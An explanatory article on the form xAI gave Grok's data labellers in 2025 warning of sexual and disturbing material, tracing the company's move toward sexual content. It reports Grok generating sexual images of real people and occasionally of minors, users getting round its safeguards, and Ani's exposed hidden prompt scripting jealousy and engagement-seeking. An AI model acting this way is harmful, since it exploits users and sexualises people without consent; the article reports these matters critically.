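# The xAI waiver on exposure to sexual content for staff training Grok

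## What the form said and who received it

In spring 2025 the AI company xAI sent a form to the staff who label training data for its chatbot, Grok, asking them to accept that their work would expose them to sexual, violent and disturbing material. The Washington Post made the form public in February 2026, in an investigation of how Grok had come to produce sexualised images of real people, and called it a waiver. The name has stuck, though it may mislead, because people who sign a waiver ordinarily give up a right, and nothing in the published wording has them do so. Former employees took the form as an early sign that xAI meant to attract users with sexual content. It can also be read as a warning of the kind employers give before hazardous work, or as an attempt to shift the risk of that work onto the workers.

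Little of the form's wording is public. In *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, an article for the Independent that draws on the Post's investigation, Dodds quotes xAI's description of the material as "sensitive, violent, sexual, and/or other offensive or disturbing content". He also quotes warnings that working with it might be "disturbing, traumatizing" and might cause "psychological stress". According to Dodds, employees who signed stated that they were willing to work with the material and understood how it might affect them. Knobloch, in *Media report*, an article for the German technology site Heise, puts the request more strongly, writing that xAI wanted staff to commit to working with obscene content, including sexual content.

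Sexual material is one item among several on the list, and the words "and/or other" extend the list to almost anything unpleasant. The quoted fragments also leave open where the material would come from (users' requests, pictures collected from the web, Grok's own output) and what the staff were to do with it. Staff have to look at a pornographic request whether they are teaching Grok to refuse it or to fulfil it. xAI was blunter about the harm, using the word "traumatizing". That is a strong word for an employer to put in writing about its own work, and it is hard to read except as a sign that someone at the company expected a few of the staff to be harmed.

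Staff received the form some weeks before Elon Musk, xAI's founder and head, left his US government post in late May 2025. He had been leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting agency. The Post obtained a copy of the form, and two former employees confirmed it, so it is one of the better-supported parts of the investigation. Much of the rest relies on the memories of people who would not give their names. Knobloch mentions half a dozen former employees, and Dodds mentions at least seven. The copy shows that the form existed and some of what it said, but not who ordered it or why. Musk, X and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions.

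According to Dodds's summary of the former employees' accounts, Musk began spending long hours at xAI's offices and pressing staff to raise user engagement around May and June 2025. The form came earlier, so it cannot have been a response to that push, though it may have been preparation for it.

### xAI, Grok and X

Grok is a generative AI chatbot that produces text or images in response to users' requests. xAI develops it and distributes it to the public through X, formerly Twitter, according to a consumer-protection lawsuit over the chatbot by the City of Baltimore (2026). Grok first appeared in 2023, and Elon Musk presented it as a "truth-seeking" alternative to rival chatbots, which he considers captured by progressive politics.

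Grok also had a reputation for permissiveness from the start. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which Virginia's attorney general recalls that xAI advertised early on that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". If a company advertises that its chatbot will answer requests that others reject, people will send it those requests, and the employees who review samples of the traffic will read them.

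Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X and later merged it into xAI. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and has since been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. It was still called xAI when it sent out the form. Because of the mergers, one owner now controls the network where people post Grok's images, the chatbot that makes them, and the department that trains the chatbot.

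### The human data team

That department is the human data team, which oversees the people who write and label Grok's training data. xAI calls these people AI tutors. According to Engadget, the tutors were the company's largest team in September 2025, and they sorted raw data and gave it context so that the model could use it.

Tutors routinely label Grok's responses. Suppose someone asks Grok for a bedtime story about a fox, and the model drafts two. A tutor reads both, marks the second as better, and notes that the first is too frightening for a small child. xAI can use that judgement, along with many thousands like it, to train the model to write stories more like the ones tutors preferred. Whatever the task, tutors have to look at the material before judging it, so they find out that a request is for a story about sex or a crime by reading it.

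*AI Tutor (Full-Time)*, an undated xAI job advertisement, offered $35 to $65 an hour for labelling text, voice and video, with writing assignments and some recording of the tutor's own voice or image. The job was remote, full-time and temporary, lasting about six months with a possible extension, and it included medical insurance in some countries. Tutors could work from a personal computer, so any material they were assigned might appear on it at home. xAI paid more for more specialised work. *Safety Tutor*, its advertisement for people who would train Grok to resist misuse, gave a range of $45 to $100 an hour. xAI (2026) advertised a later role online from March to June 2026 at $45 to $70 an hour in the United States, with health insurance, a retirement plan and paid sick leave for eligible staff.

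Neither the general advertisement nor the one for safety tutors mentions sexual, violent or disturbing material. In the safety advertisement, which comes closest, xAI asks for experience in jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and a commitment to reducing the danger from radiological and biological weapons. xAI may have warned applicants at interview or in the contract, but a person who took the job based on either advertisement alone would have had little reason to expect the form.

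On the night of Friday 12 September 2025, xAI emailed its general tutors to say it was cutting their numbers. At least 500 people lost their jobs, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), which cited Business Insider. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* puts the team at 1,500 before the cut and about 1,000 after it, and membership of the tutors' Slack channel fell by about the same amount. Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* quotes the email, which said that xAI wanted specialists instead and told each recipient that "your employment with xAI will conclude". The company quickly cut off their access to its systems but promised to pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November.

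Many people who label data for AI companies are freelancers or work through outside contractors. Judging by the word "employment", the email, the benefits and the fixed end date, these tutors were xAI's own employees on temporary contracts. That affects what the company owed them and how free they were to refuse a form, since someone six months into a job that may not be renewed has reasons to go along with the employer's requests.

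It is unclear how many people received the form. Knobloch refers to members of the human data team, and Dodds only to "some employees". The figure of 1,500 dates from September, some months after the form went out, so it gives only a sense of scale. Given the layoff and the short contracts, many recipients had probably left by the time the Post published. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the department still had hundreds of experts, in subjects from finance to science, when an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet business took charge of it in June 2026.

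### Acknowledgement, consent or release

The Post called the form a waiver, but whether the staff signed away a right to sue depends on whether it contained an acknowledgement, a consent, or a release. If a paint shop worker signs a statement that her foreman has told her the fumes can damage her lungs, that is an acknowledgement of the risk. If she signs that she agrees to work in the spray booth anyway, that is a consent. A release is a promise that she will not bring a claim if the fumes make her ill. A single form can contain all three, but none implies another, so she can acknowledge the risk and agree to take it without giving up any claim.

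The published quotations from xAI's form best support reading it as an acknowledgement of risk. They mention trauma and psychological stress, and Dodds reports that signers stated they understood the risk. The evidence that the form also recorded consent is decent but slightly weaker, because the key words, that staff were "willing" to work with the content or would "commit" to it, are Dodds's and Knobloch's own and not quotations from the form. Both writers were summarising the same investigation and both describe an agreement to do the work, so the gist is probably right. How binding the agreement was is less clear, since a tutor could be willing to see disturbing material without promising to handle whatever the company sends.

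For a release there is no published support at all. No quoted fragment mentions claims, liability or a right to sue.

That silence can be compared with the wording of another xAI form from the same spring. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company wanted some AI tutors to supply recordings of their faces and voices, to make its animated characters more lifelike. Fudzilla, a technology news site, quotes from that report that xAI asked those tutors for a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free" licence over their likeness. A licence grants permission while a release gives up a claim, but the two have a similar effect in practice, because a tutor who has granted such a licence can hardly object when the company uses their face or voice within its terms. Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’* adds that a company lawyer addressed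 the tutors at a meeting in April, and that xAI denies forcing them.

So xAI had legal language available when it wanted its tutors to hand over a right that spring. The public parts of the exposure form contain no such language, which slightly supports reading the form as a warning with an agreement to work attached. The evidence is weak because reporters quote the vivid parts of a document, such as the word "traumatizing", and the form could also contain a release that none of them thought worth printing.

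### Business Insider's earlier report

Business Insider (2025) learned before the Post did that xAI's staff were signing such papers. On 21 September 2025, nine days after the layoff emails, it published an investigation of the explicit material that workers reviewed while training Grok. At least twelve current and former workers said they had encountered such material, some of it illegal. Tangermann writes in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that they came across it regularly.

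Many of the workers also said they had signed agreements acknowledging that they might be exposed to sensitive or disturbing content. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025), which summarises the investigation, the agreements covered both adult-content projects and ordinary labelling. Workers said this was because explicit requests could turn up without warning in any kind of task. Unlike a tutor on an adult project, who knows roughly what to expect, a tutor on general labelling may open an explicit request after forty harmless ones.

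These agreements and the Post's form may be the same document, in which case the workers' account would show how xAI used it. The employer, department and subject are the same, and the dates are at most a few months apart. Both reports also use the words "sensitive" and "disturbing", though in Storyboard18's case the words may be the journalist's. This isn't proof, because Storyboard18 neither dates the agreements nor quotes them, and it refers to several agreements across different kinds of project. xAI might have had one general form for the whole team and further ones for adult projects, or it might have had people sign the same template when they joined and again at the start of each new assignment. Anyone hired after the spring presumably signed something as well. It is sensible to treat the two reports as evidence of one practice and leave open whether they describe the same document.

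Even so, the two reports support each other. The Post gave the season and some of the exact wording. Business Insider's workers said that people had signed, a point on which later retellings of the Post's story differ. Dodds says employees were asked to sign, while the newsletter Big Technology says some of them did. The workers' account is also evidence against the idea that such forms were only for staff on pornographic projects. If xAI asked people doing general labelling to sign, either it expected explicit material throughout its data or its lawyers preferred to cover everyone. The workers' own explanation favours the first possibility.

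### What is not public

The largest gap is the form's full text. Without it, readers have to infer from a few fragments whether the form bound the signer to anything, promised any help, or addressed legal claims.

It is also not known whether staff had to sign the form. "Willing" suggests a choice, but the word may have been a formality. A similar question arose over the likeness licence. At the April meeting, as Fudzilla retells it, the company did not make clear whether tutors could refuse, and a week later it notified them that recording audio or joining video sessions was a "job requirement". The advertisement for general tutors uses the same phrase. xAI was therefore able, that spring, to turn a request to these workers into a condition of the job within days, but nobody has shown that it did so with the exposure form.

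It is equally unclear what happened to anyone who refused. xAI could easily have kept them off adult projects. General labelling is harder, because if explicit requests surface unpredictably, the only way to keep them from one tutor is to have someone else, or software, screen the queue first. In that case, refusing might have meant leaving the work altogether. This is a guess based on how the work must have run, since no published account describes a person who declined.

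The reports on the form do not mention counselling, shorter shifts or a way to blur images before opening them, though an employer who warns of trauma might be expected to offer such support. The job advertisements list only general benefits. Health insurance may pay for a therapist in the countries where tutors had it. It is not publicly known whether xAI provided any support for this particular hazard, before or after staff signed.

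The Post's word "waiver" and the published fragments suggest different answers about whether signers gave up legal claims. xAI could quickly clear this up by releasing the form. It has answered other questions about its tutors, referring Reuters to its plans for specialists after the layoff and disputing the account of the likeness licence, but it did not reply when the Post asked for comment.

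## Three readings of the form

Former xAI employees who received the form took it as a sign of what the company was about to build. The other two main readings, that such a form is a proper warning and that it pushes responsibility onto the people who sign it, come from companies and lawyers discussing similar work elsewhere. xAI has not publicly defended or explained its form.

### The form as a sign of a new product

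Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, the Washington Post's own account of its investigation, that the form alarmed some members of the human data team. xAI's website gave the company's purpose as accelerating "human scientific discovery", and a form about sexual and violent material fit poorly with that purpose. These employees began to think that xAI might now produce whatever would attract and keep users. They later said they had been right, since within months the team was training Grok on sexual conversations.

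A personnel form can hint at a product plan because a company has to train a model before it can launch a new feature, and the trainers see the material well before customers see the result. Managers also have to tell the personnel department what the new work involves so that it can recruit people willing to do it. If a bakery that has never used nuts asks its staff to declare nut allergies, they can guess that it plans to start using nuts, even if it has announced nothing. The guess is stronger if the employer would rather not ask. xAI's warning of trauma could put off recruits, so the company probably expected staff to encounter such material fairly often.

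xAI's recruiting pointed the same way. Soon after Musk returned to the company's offices, Siddiqui and colleagues report, a human resources note told the human data team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material. A company that screens new recruits for this presumably expects the work to continue. The reporters also have Musk back at the offices by early spring, sooner than Dodds's summary suggests, so the form may have followed his return and not preceded it.

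Requests to record staff members' faces may have been another early sign. For one such project, called Skippy, xAI approached more than 200 people, and some opted out. According to Futurism's *Grok's New Face*, which relies on documents that Business Insider obtained, this was long before xAI announced its animated companions, such as the flirtatious anime character Ani. Futurism could not establish whether the recordings were connected to the companions. If they were, staff had been helping to make a product xAI had not yet announced.

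As for motive, David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told Siddiqui and colleagues that AI companies are trying to show that they are gaining users and have something people might pay for. Sexual content could plausibly help with both.

Two American states have since made a similar argument about Grok itself. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes him as saying that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general, Dan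 Rayfield, made nearly the same charge in a press release. The suits are about what the companies released and what they told consumers, and they draw heavily on press investigations, so they add little independent evidence for what the former employees suspected.

### The form as a proper warning

Few would dispute that people who will spend their working day with disturbing material should hear about it beforehand and be free to decline. Other employers have defended similar notices on roughly these grounds, and lawyers who advise employers recommend giving them.

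Lawyers writing in Workforce Bulletin, a blog of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explain that a model must learn to recognise harmful content before it can filter it out, and that it learns from examples that people repeatedly label. Even a company whose model refuses every sexual request therefore needs people to look at sexual content. The lawyers advise employers to tell workers what kinds of data they will label, let them opt out of disturbing material, train them in how to approach it, and provide mental-health support that covers prevention as well as treatment. Their advice responds to a lawsuit against Scale AI, a data-labelling company, in which workers complain, among other things, that they had too little warning, a complaint that other employers could face if they tell their staff nothing.

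Accenture, which ran a moderation site for YouTube, gave the employer's view when The Verge asked about a form on which its moderators acknowledged a risk of PTSD. A spokeswoman said the company regularly updates what it tells people so that they have "a clear understanding of the work they do". Twitter, before Musk bought it, said it told new employees and contract staff that they might have to view sensitive material. Some notice of this kind was therefore normal at Twitter, now X, before Grok existed.

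Workers who were not warned in time can offer strong support for early warnings. Some of the YouTube moderators had been doing the job for more than a year before Accenture explained the risk, and one told The Verge that they would never have taken the job had they known how it would affect them. On this view, the human resources note at xAI, which added to the former employees' suspicions, was good practice, because a candidate can turn down an offer more easily than a tutor on a short contract can refuse a new task.

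xAI may also have used the form to warn tutors about explicit material in their existing work, without planning any new product. Users' explicit requests reached tutors during ordinary labelling. According to Storyboard18, xAI also told its workers to flag CSAM and other illegal content in an internal system, so that the company could quarantine it and keep it out of future training data. At least some of their exposure therefore came from work meant to prevent Grok from being trained on such material.

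### The case for allowing adult content

Even if xAI meant Grok to produce sexual material, the form could still have been a proper warning and the product could have been defensible. In many countries, adults may legally read erotica and watch films with nudity, and companies may make both. No one is obviously wronged when a chatbot writes a love scene for an adult who asked for one.

Musk has defended Grok along these lines. In January 2026, during the scandal over sexualised images of real people, he said that with its adult setting on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", according to Tech Digest's *Grok AI Blocks Sexualised Images of Real People as Regulatory Pressure Mounts*. He compared this with R-rated films in the United States, which people under 17 may see in a cinema only with a parent or adult guardian, and said that the rules would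 vary with each country's law. On 12 March 2026 he wrote that Grok Imagine, the image and video generator, may show whatever an R-rated film may show, according to Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards* (2026). Both statements came long after xAI sent out the form, so they are poor evidence of what it was planning at the time. They also concern pictures and video, while much of the sexual material that former employees describe was conversation.

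Under Musk's standard, Grok may produce some nudity but should refuse to sexualise real people or minors. The company responded similarly to the Oregon and Virginia suits, telling Silverman that it designed Grok Imagine's protections to refuse explicit images of real people or minors. It blamed the abuse on users who had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards. Musk has also described outside pressure as a threat to free expression. The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* quotes him accusing the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship".

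The companies may not have kept to that standard. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on 14 January 2026 X announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including paying subscribers. In the same statement, X said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where this is illegal, which left The Record unsure which restrictions applied everywhere and which only in some countries. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such images in the Grok app after the announcement.

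xAI's instructions to its tutors also favoured permissiveness. New tutors had to review a training document with ten points to prioritise when rating Grok's answers. They were to treat personal freedom as a guiding principle and mark down answers that moralised, preached or judged, according to Business Insider reporting carried by BusinessGhana as *Inside Grok's war on woke*. The document was in use by early 2025, before the form went out. By its standards, lecturing an adult who asks for a love scene is a bad answer. Someone who took those principles seriously could decide to allow adult content without considering user numbers.

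A permissive rule also creates more work for labellers. In Business Insider's *Behind Grok’s sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, warns that not drawing a hard line leaves a company with a more complex problem and more grey areas. A model that refuses all nudity mainly has to recognise nudity. To follow Musk's rule, it also has to distinguish real people from invented ones and adults from teenagers, and somebody has to check the doubtful cases. If adult content is a legitimate product, the staff who train the model need a fuller warning than staff at a company that bans such content.

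### The form as a way of shifting blame

Lawyers who take the workers' side have objected to a form of this type that Accenture used for YouTube moderators. Their arguments apply to xAI's form only as far as the two are alike.

Hugh Baran, a staff attorney at the National Employment Law Project, an American nonprofit, reviewed Accenture's form for The Verge and called it "reverse psychology". He thought it encouraged moderators to blame themselves for any harm the job did to their mental health, when companies should instead redesign the work to make it safe.

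A signed warning might keep workers from complaining about a hazard that their employer could reduce. For example, a paint shop could improve its ventilation but instead has a worker sign a statement about fumes. When she starts to cough, she remembers the warning and decides that she misjudged how well her lungs would cope. She is too embarrassed to complain about something she agreed to. Her foreman hears no complaint and sees no reason to buy a fan, and the next worker gets the same form. This can happen even if nobody lies and the warning is accurate.

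Baran saw a similar effect on legal claims. He said that moderators forced to sign might be less likely to sue if the work disabled them, even though their employer would still be liable for the harm. If he is right, some injured workers could go without compensation they are owed.

Siddiqui and colleagues write that xAI's form asked staff to "pledge" to work with the material, which makes this argument easier to apply. "Pledge" is the reporters' word, but if it is accurate, the form did more than notify staff. A tutor who found the work unbearable after a month would then feel that she was breaking a promise as well as asking for a different task.

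Other objections to Accenture's form are harder to apply to xAI's. Alreen Haeggquist, an employee-rights lawyer in California, worried that moderators could be fired for following Accenture's instruction to tell a supervisor or human resources if the work was harming their mental health. The published fragments of xAI's form contain no similar instruction.

### Where the readings conflict

xAI could have been planning a sexual product and also have warned its staff about it in good faith. It could have given an honest warning and done nothing else to make the work safer, in which case both the employers' lawyers and Baran would have a point. A tutor who received the form might have been glad to know, suspected what was coming, and wondered why the company was offering her a form and not a counsellor.

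The readings conflict when someone treats one as the whole explanation. If xAI was only taking a routine precaution against what users were already sending, the form is not evidence of its plans. If staff had a real choice and real help, Baran's objection is much weaker. If they could not refuse, the form may still have been useful as a warning, but xAI could hardly cite it as proof that they consented freely.

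Four questions would help to settle how much there is in each reading:

- **Did the training work change around the time of the form?** If tutors had been labelling sexual material all along, xAI may simply have been late in warning them. The former employees' suspicion is much stronger if the company had previously told staff to skip such material and then had them label it.
- **What were the labels for?** Labels that taught Grok to fulfil sexual requests would show that xAI wanted it to produce such content, while labels that taught it to refuse them would not.
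- **Does a warning protect the person who receives it, and is xAI's like those that other companies give?** A warning that does not reduce harm is weak evidence of care unless practical help comes with it. And if companies that ban sexual content hand their staff much the same form, the wording says little about what xAI meant to sell.
- **Does a signature shift liability from the employer to the worker?** If it does not, the case against the form depends on what the people who signed it believed they had given up.

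## What changed in xAI's work on sexual content, and what staff warned

xAI was already working on sexual content when it sent out the form. Grok's "sexy" and "unhinged" voice modes had come out in February 2025, and an internal effort called Project Rabbit had probably begun to bring tutors recordings of users' explicit conversations. The form therefore did not mark the company's first step in that direction. It may have marked a bigger one, since over the following months xAI changed what its staff could label and released a flirtatious companion with instructions to keep people talking.

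Most of the dates for events inside xAI come from investigations by the Washington Post and Business Insider, whose sources recalled the season more often than the exact day. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* (2025) retells Business Insider's findings and gives the dates for that project.

| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI releases the "sexy" and "unhinged" voice modes | Public release |
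| Spring 2025 | xAI pauses Project Rabbit | Storyboard18 |
| Some weeks before late May 2025 | xAI sends the form | Siddiqui and colleagues, from a copy and two former employees |
| Between early spring and early summer 2025 | A personnel note tells the human data team to ask job candidates about explicit material | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| By summer 2025 | xAI no longer has staff skip sexual material | Siddiqui and colleagues, from two people |
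| July 2025 | xAI releases the companion Ani | Public release |
| August 2025 | Project Rabbit ends | Storyboard18 |
| Early December 2025 | Three senior employees responsible for safety announce that they are leaving | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| December 2025 | xAI opens its image-editing tools to everyone on X | Siddiqui and colleagues; Rankin |
| Late December 2025 to early January 2026 | Users have Grok make sexualised images of real people in huge numbers | Siddiqui and colleagues |

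### Projects Rabbit and Fluffy

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025) reports that Business Insider interviewed more than 30 workers, twelve of whom described explicit material, including users' requests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The share of all xAI tutors who met such material can't be inferred from these numbers, because reporters look for people who have something to tell them and the human data team was many times larger than the sample. But the twelve accounts are enough to establish that the work existed and that it involved pictures, video and sound.

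Project Rabbit started as an attempt to improve Grok's spoken conversation. Tutors transcribed recordings of people talking to the chatbot, and many of those people wanted to talk about sex. One former employee called the result "basically audio porn". Tangermann quotes another as saying that users "clearly didn't understand that there's people on the other end listening".

The project had two branches. "Rabbit" handled adult themes, while "Fluffy" was supposed to teach Grok to converse with children. Separating them was sensible, and it also suggests that xAI had a use for the adult recordings, since it could otherwise have discarded them instead of creating a separate branch.

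Storyboard18 reports that employees on the project also had to read semi-pornographic scripts. These are stronger evidence of xAI's intentions than the transcripts are, because somebody at the company has to write or choose a script. Users will send a chatbot explicit requests whether or not its maker wants them, so a tutor who transcribes one may only be handling what a user sent.

It is less certain how much of this came before the form. Storyboard18 says xAI paused the project in spring 2025 and resumed it after the rollout of the "sexy" and "unhinged" modes. That order is impossible if the rollout was the February release, which came before spring. Storyboard18 may have confused the order in retelling the events. Or the project may have resumed after a later release, most likely the animated companions in July, which would fit with the project's end in August and with Storyboard18's statement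 that the work helped to train those companions. Either way, the first phase had begun, and may have ended, by about the time the form went out, and the project had "quickly" turned to sexual prompts after it began.

Most of the illegal material that tutors flagged for quarantine came from users. But on rare occasions Grok itself had generated sexual material involving minors, months before anyone outside the company was counting such images.

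How well the quarantine worked is now in dispute. In a proposed class action filed in August 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI recycled abusive outputs to train Grok further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Yildirim (2026), in *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*, reports the same claim. No court has tested it. The claim and the workers' account could both be true, because the workers could only flag what they saw. If xAI also trained on outputs that no tutor had reviewed, illegal images could have entered the training data even if every tutor followed the rule.

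The workers' flags should also have led to reports to the authorities. Tangermann writes that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, received none from xAI for 2024, although OpenAI and Anthropic both filed some. The figure covers the year before the form, so it doesn't show what xAI did with material that tutors flagged in 2025.

### Hiring, labelling instructions and explicit audio

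Siddiqui and colleagues tie the personnel note about job candidates only to Musk's gradual return to xAI, so it could have come before or after the form. According to Storyboard18, Business Insider also found that by September xAI was looking for recruits who had experience with adult content or were comfortable labelling it.

Three people told the Post that xAI had originally advised workers on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, because reviewing it might teach the chatbot to make it. That advice had changed by summer 2025, according to two people. Someone who worked with Grok's image generator learned that it was now fine to label AI-made nude images of people.

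If the three people remember the reason correctly, xAI understood that labelling sexual images could make Grok better at producing them, and later allowed the labelling anyway. It may have had an innocent reason, such as deciding that its old rule left it too few examples of nudity to train its filters. The reports do not include the labelling guidelines, which would show whether a tutor who opened a nude image was rating its quality or marking it to be blocked.

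The purpose is clearer for audio. A manager told the Post that in the months after the form, team members were suddenly exposed to a stream of sexually charged recordings. Some came from people in Tesla cars talking to the built-in chatbot, and others from users' sexual exchanges with Grok elsewhere. According to the Post, the recordings surfaced as the team worked to train Grok to take part in such conversations. Tesla began putting Grok into its cars in July 2025, so the recordings from cars probably date from that month or later.

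Another employee, who worked on Grok's speech recognition, said the team regularly trained it on explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence. This training alone does not show much about xAI's plans, since a model has to recognise what people are saying before it can refuse their requests. Only the manager said what the work was for, and that account is one person's recollection.

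The old instruction to skip sexual material is also hard to reconcile with Project Rabbit, whose tutors were transcribing it. xAI may have exempted the project, or different managers may have followed different rules. In either case, a tutor labelling images in early 2025 might have thought xAI fairly cautious about sex, while a tutor on Rabbit would not have.

### Ani and "user active seconds"

In mid-July 2025, xAI released its first animated companions to paying SuperGrok subscribers. They included Ani and a crass red panda called Bad Rudy. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes Grok's description of them as characters that "can handle NSFW modes" (NSFW means "not safe for work").

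A companion of this kind runs on hidden instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, describing the character it should play. The Post obtained Ani's instructions from the source code of Grok's website, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that the site had exposed them along with those for several other characters. Ani's instructions described her as "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and told the model to expect the user's undivided adoration. They also included the line "You're always a little horny and aren't afraid to go full Literotica", a reference to a website for erotic stories. xAI instructed another companion to add a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled.

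These instructions are much better evidence of what xAI wanted than the form is, because an employer may warn its staff about sexual content for many reasons but would not write that line for Ani as a precaution. They don't show how much the tutors contributed, since a company can write such a text in an afternoon without labelling anything.

Alex Cardinell, whose company Nomi AI lets users design romantic chatbots, argues in The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* that people who come for romance also talk about other things. Other supporters say AI companions can comfort lonely people. The main objection in the article is about children. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, Meta and 10 other companies urging them to protect children from erotic AI content.

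Musk was meanwhile pressing xAI's staff to adopt a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which counts the time people spend conversing with Grok. Two people told the Post that he championed it in one meeting after another. The measure isn't specific to sexual content, but it favours products that keep people talking. Someone who asks Grok for the time of a train and gets a correct answer adds perhaps ten seconds, while someone who spends three hours with Ani adds more than ten thousand. A character who sulks when the user's attention wanders would help to raise the count.

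### A new policy or late paperwork

The form probably came late for tutors on Project Rabbit. If the workers who spoke to Business Insider are right about how the project developed, these tutors were listening to explicit recordings before xAI asked them to sign it. The form did give early notice of a real change to tutors who labelled images and had been told to skip nude ones.

This makes an expansion more likely than a new policy. xAI had sold a "sexy" voice mode since February, so it had decided to offer sexual content before the form appeared. Afterwards, more people handled the material, and xAI used it for a wider range of products. Some employees feared that xAI would produce whatever attracted and kept users. They were close to right about the direction, which Ani's instructions show better than anything in the form does, but they were probably wrong about when it started, or at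 least late to notice.

A less sinister sequence would fit the dates equally well. xAI might have paused Project Rabbit because tutors complained about it, and its lawyers might then have insisted on a written warning before the work resumed. No former employee has described this, but the order of events alone can't rule it out. It would help a good deal to know whether xAI issued the form before or after it dropped its instruction to skip sexual material. If the instruction changed first, the form warned staff about material they were already no longer told to skip.

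### Warnings at X and xAI

The best-documented internal warnings came from safety staff at X. Two of the Post's sources said these staff repeatedly told management, in meetings and messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law.

They had a technical reason to worry. Platforms usually find CSAM by comparing pictures with a database of images already known to be illegal. This works against people who share old images, but it misses a picture Grok has just made, even one that is just as bad, because that picture isn't in any database. X had long allowed pornography, and one of the Post's sources said its filters were ill-equipped for a flood of newly generated nude images made without the subjects' consent.

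The safety staff also had trouble finding anyone to tell, because it was difficult to work out which team at xAI was responsible, according to two people. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. Even a larger team might not have taken up the problem, because its job was to prevent major harms such as the building of cyberweapons.

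A few senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour were responsible for much of the rest. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Intelligibberish's blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen and notes that none gave a reason. Their departure shortly before the image scandal looks bad for xAI but is weak evidence of a protest, given their silence and how often people leave start-ups. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* quotes an unnamed insider who said that Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on explicit content. If the insider is right, that would explain why the warnings achieved so little.

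Outsiders had also warned of the danger. On 15 August 2025, a coalition of fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America called for an investigation of Grok Imagine, according to the federation's later letter to law enforcement (Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

*New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that the state filed an 83-page complaint on 1 December 2026. The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly told xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to producing sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, even when nobody had asked for them, and that management dismissed or ignored these warnings. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk and the companies had not commented in the first reports on the suit.

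Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement does not give the dates of these warnings. The dates matter because a warning in the summer of 2025 would have given xAI months to prevent the trouble, while a complaint in the second week of January would have come after newspapers had already reported it.

None of these accounts identifies a tutor who warned management about what the work might lead to. But tutors did have the internal flagging system, and each flag on a request for CSAM was some evidence that people were trying to get it from Grok. It is not publicly known whether anyone at xAI tallied the flags.

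### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, alleging retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the complaint. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leading position within months. He says Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders.

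Kim blames Ba rather than Musk. He says Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba disregarded his wishes. According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), Kim also alleges that Ba tried to avoid safety tests that European law required for a coding model, and preferred releasing a riskier model to releasing a weaker one. The Post, by contrast, describes Musk as the person driving Grok towards sexual content. Both accounts could be true, since someone can want a racy chatbot and still object to one that helps build weapons, but Kim portrays Musk more favourably than most former employees do.

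The suit is only indirectly relevant to the form, because it describes what could happen to someone who objected. In the passages that reporters have quoted, Kim's complaint concerns discrimination and weapons of mass destruction, not sexual content. If Kim, a senior engineer, proves that xAI fired him for pressing his concerns, then a tutor on a six-month contract would have had good reason to sign the form and keep quiet.

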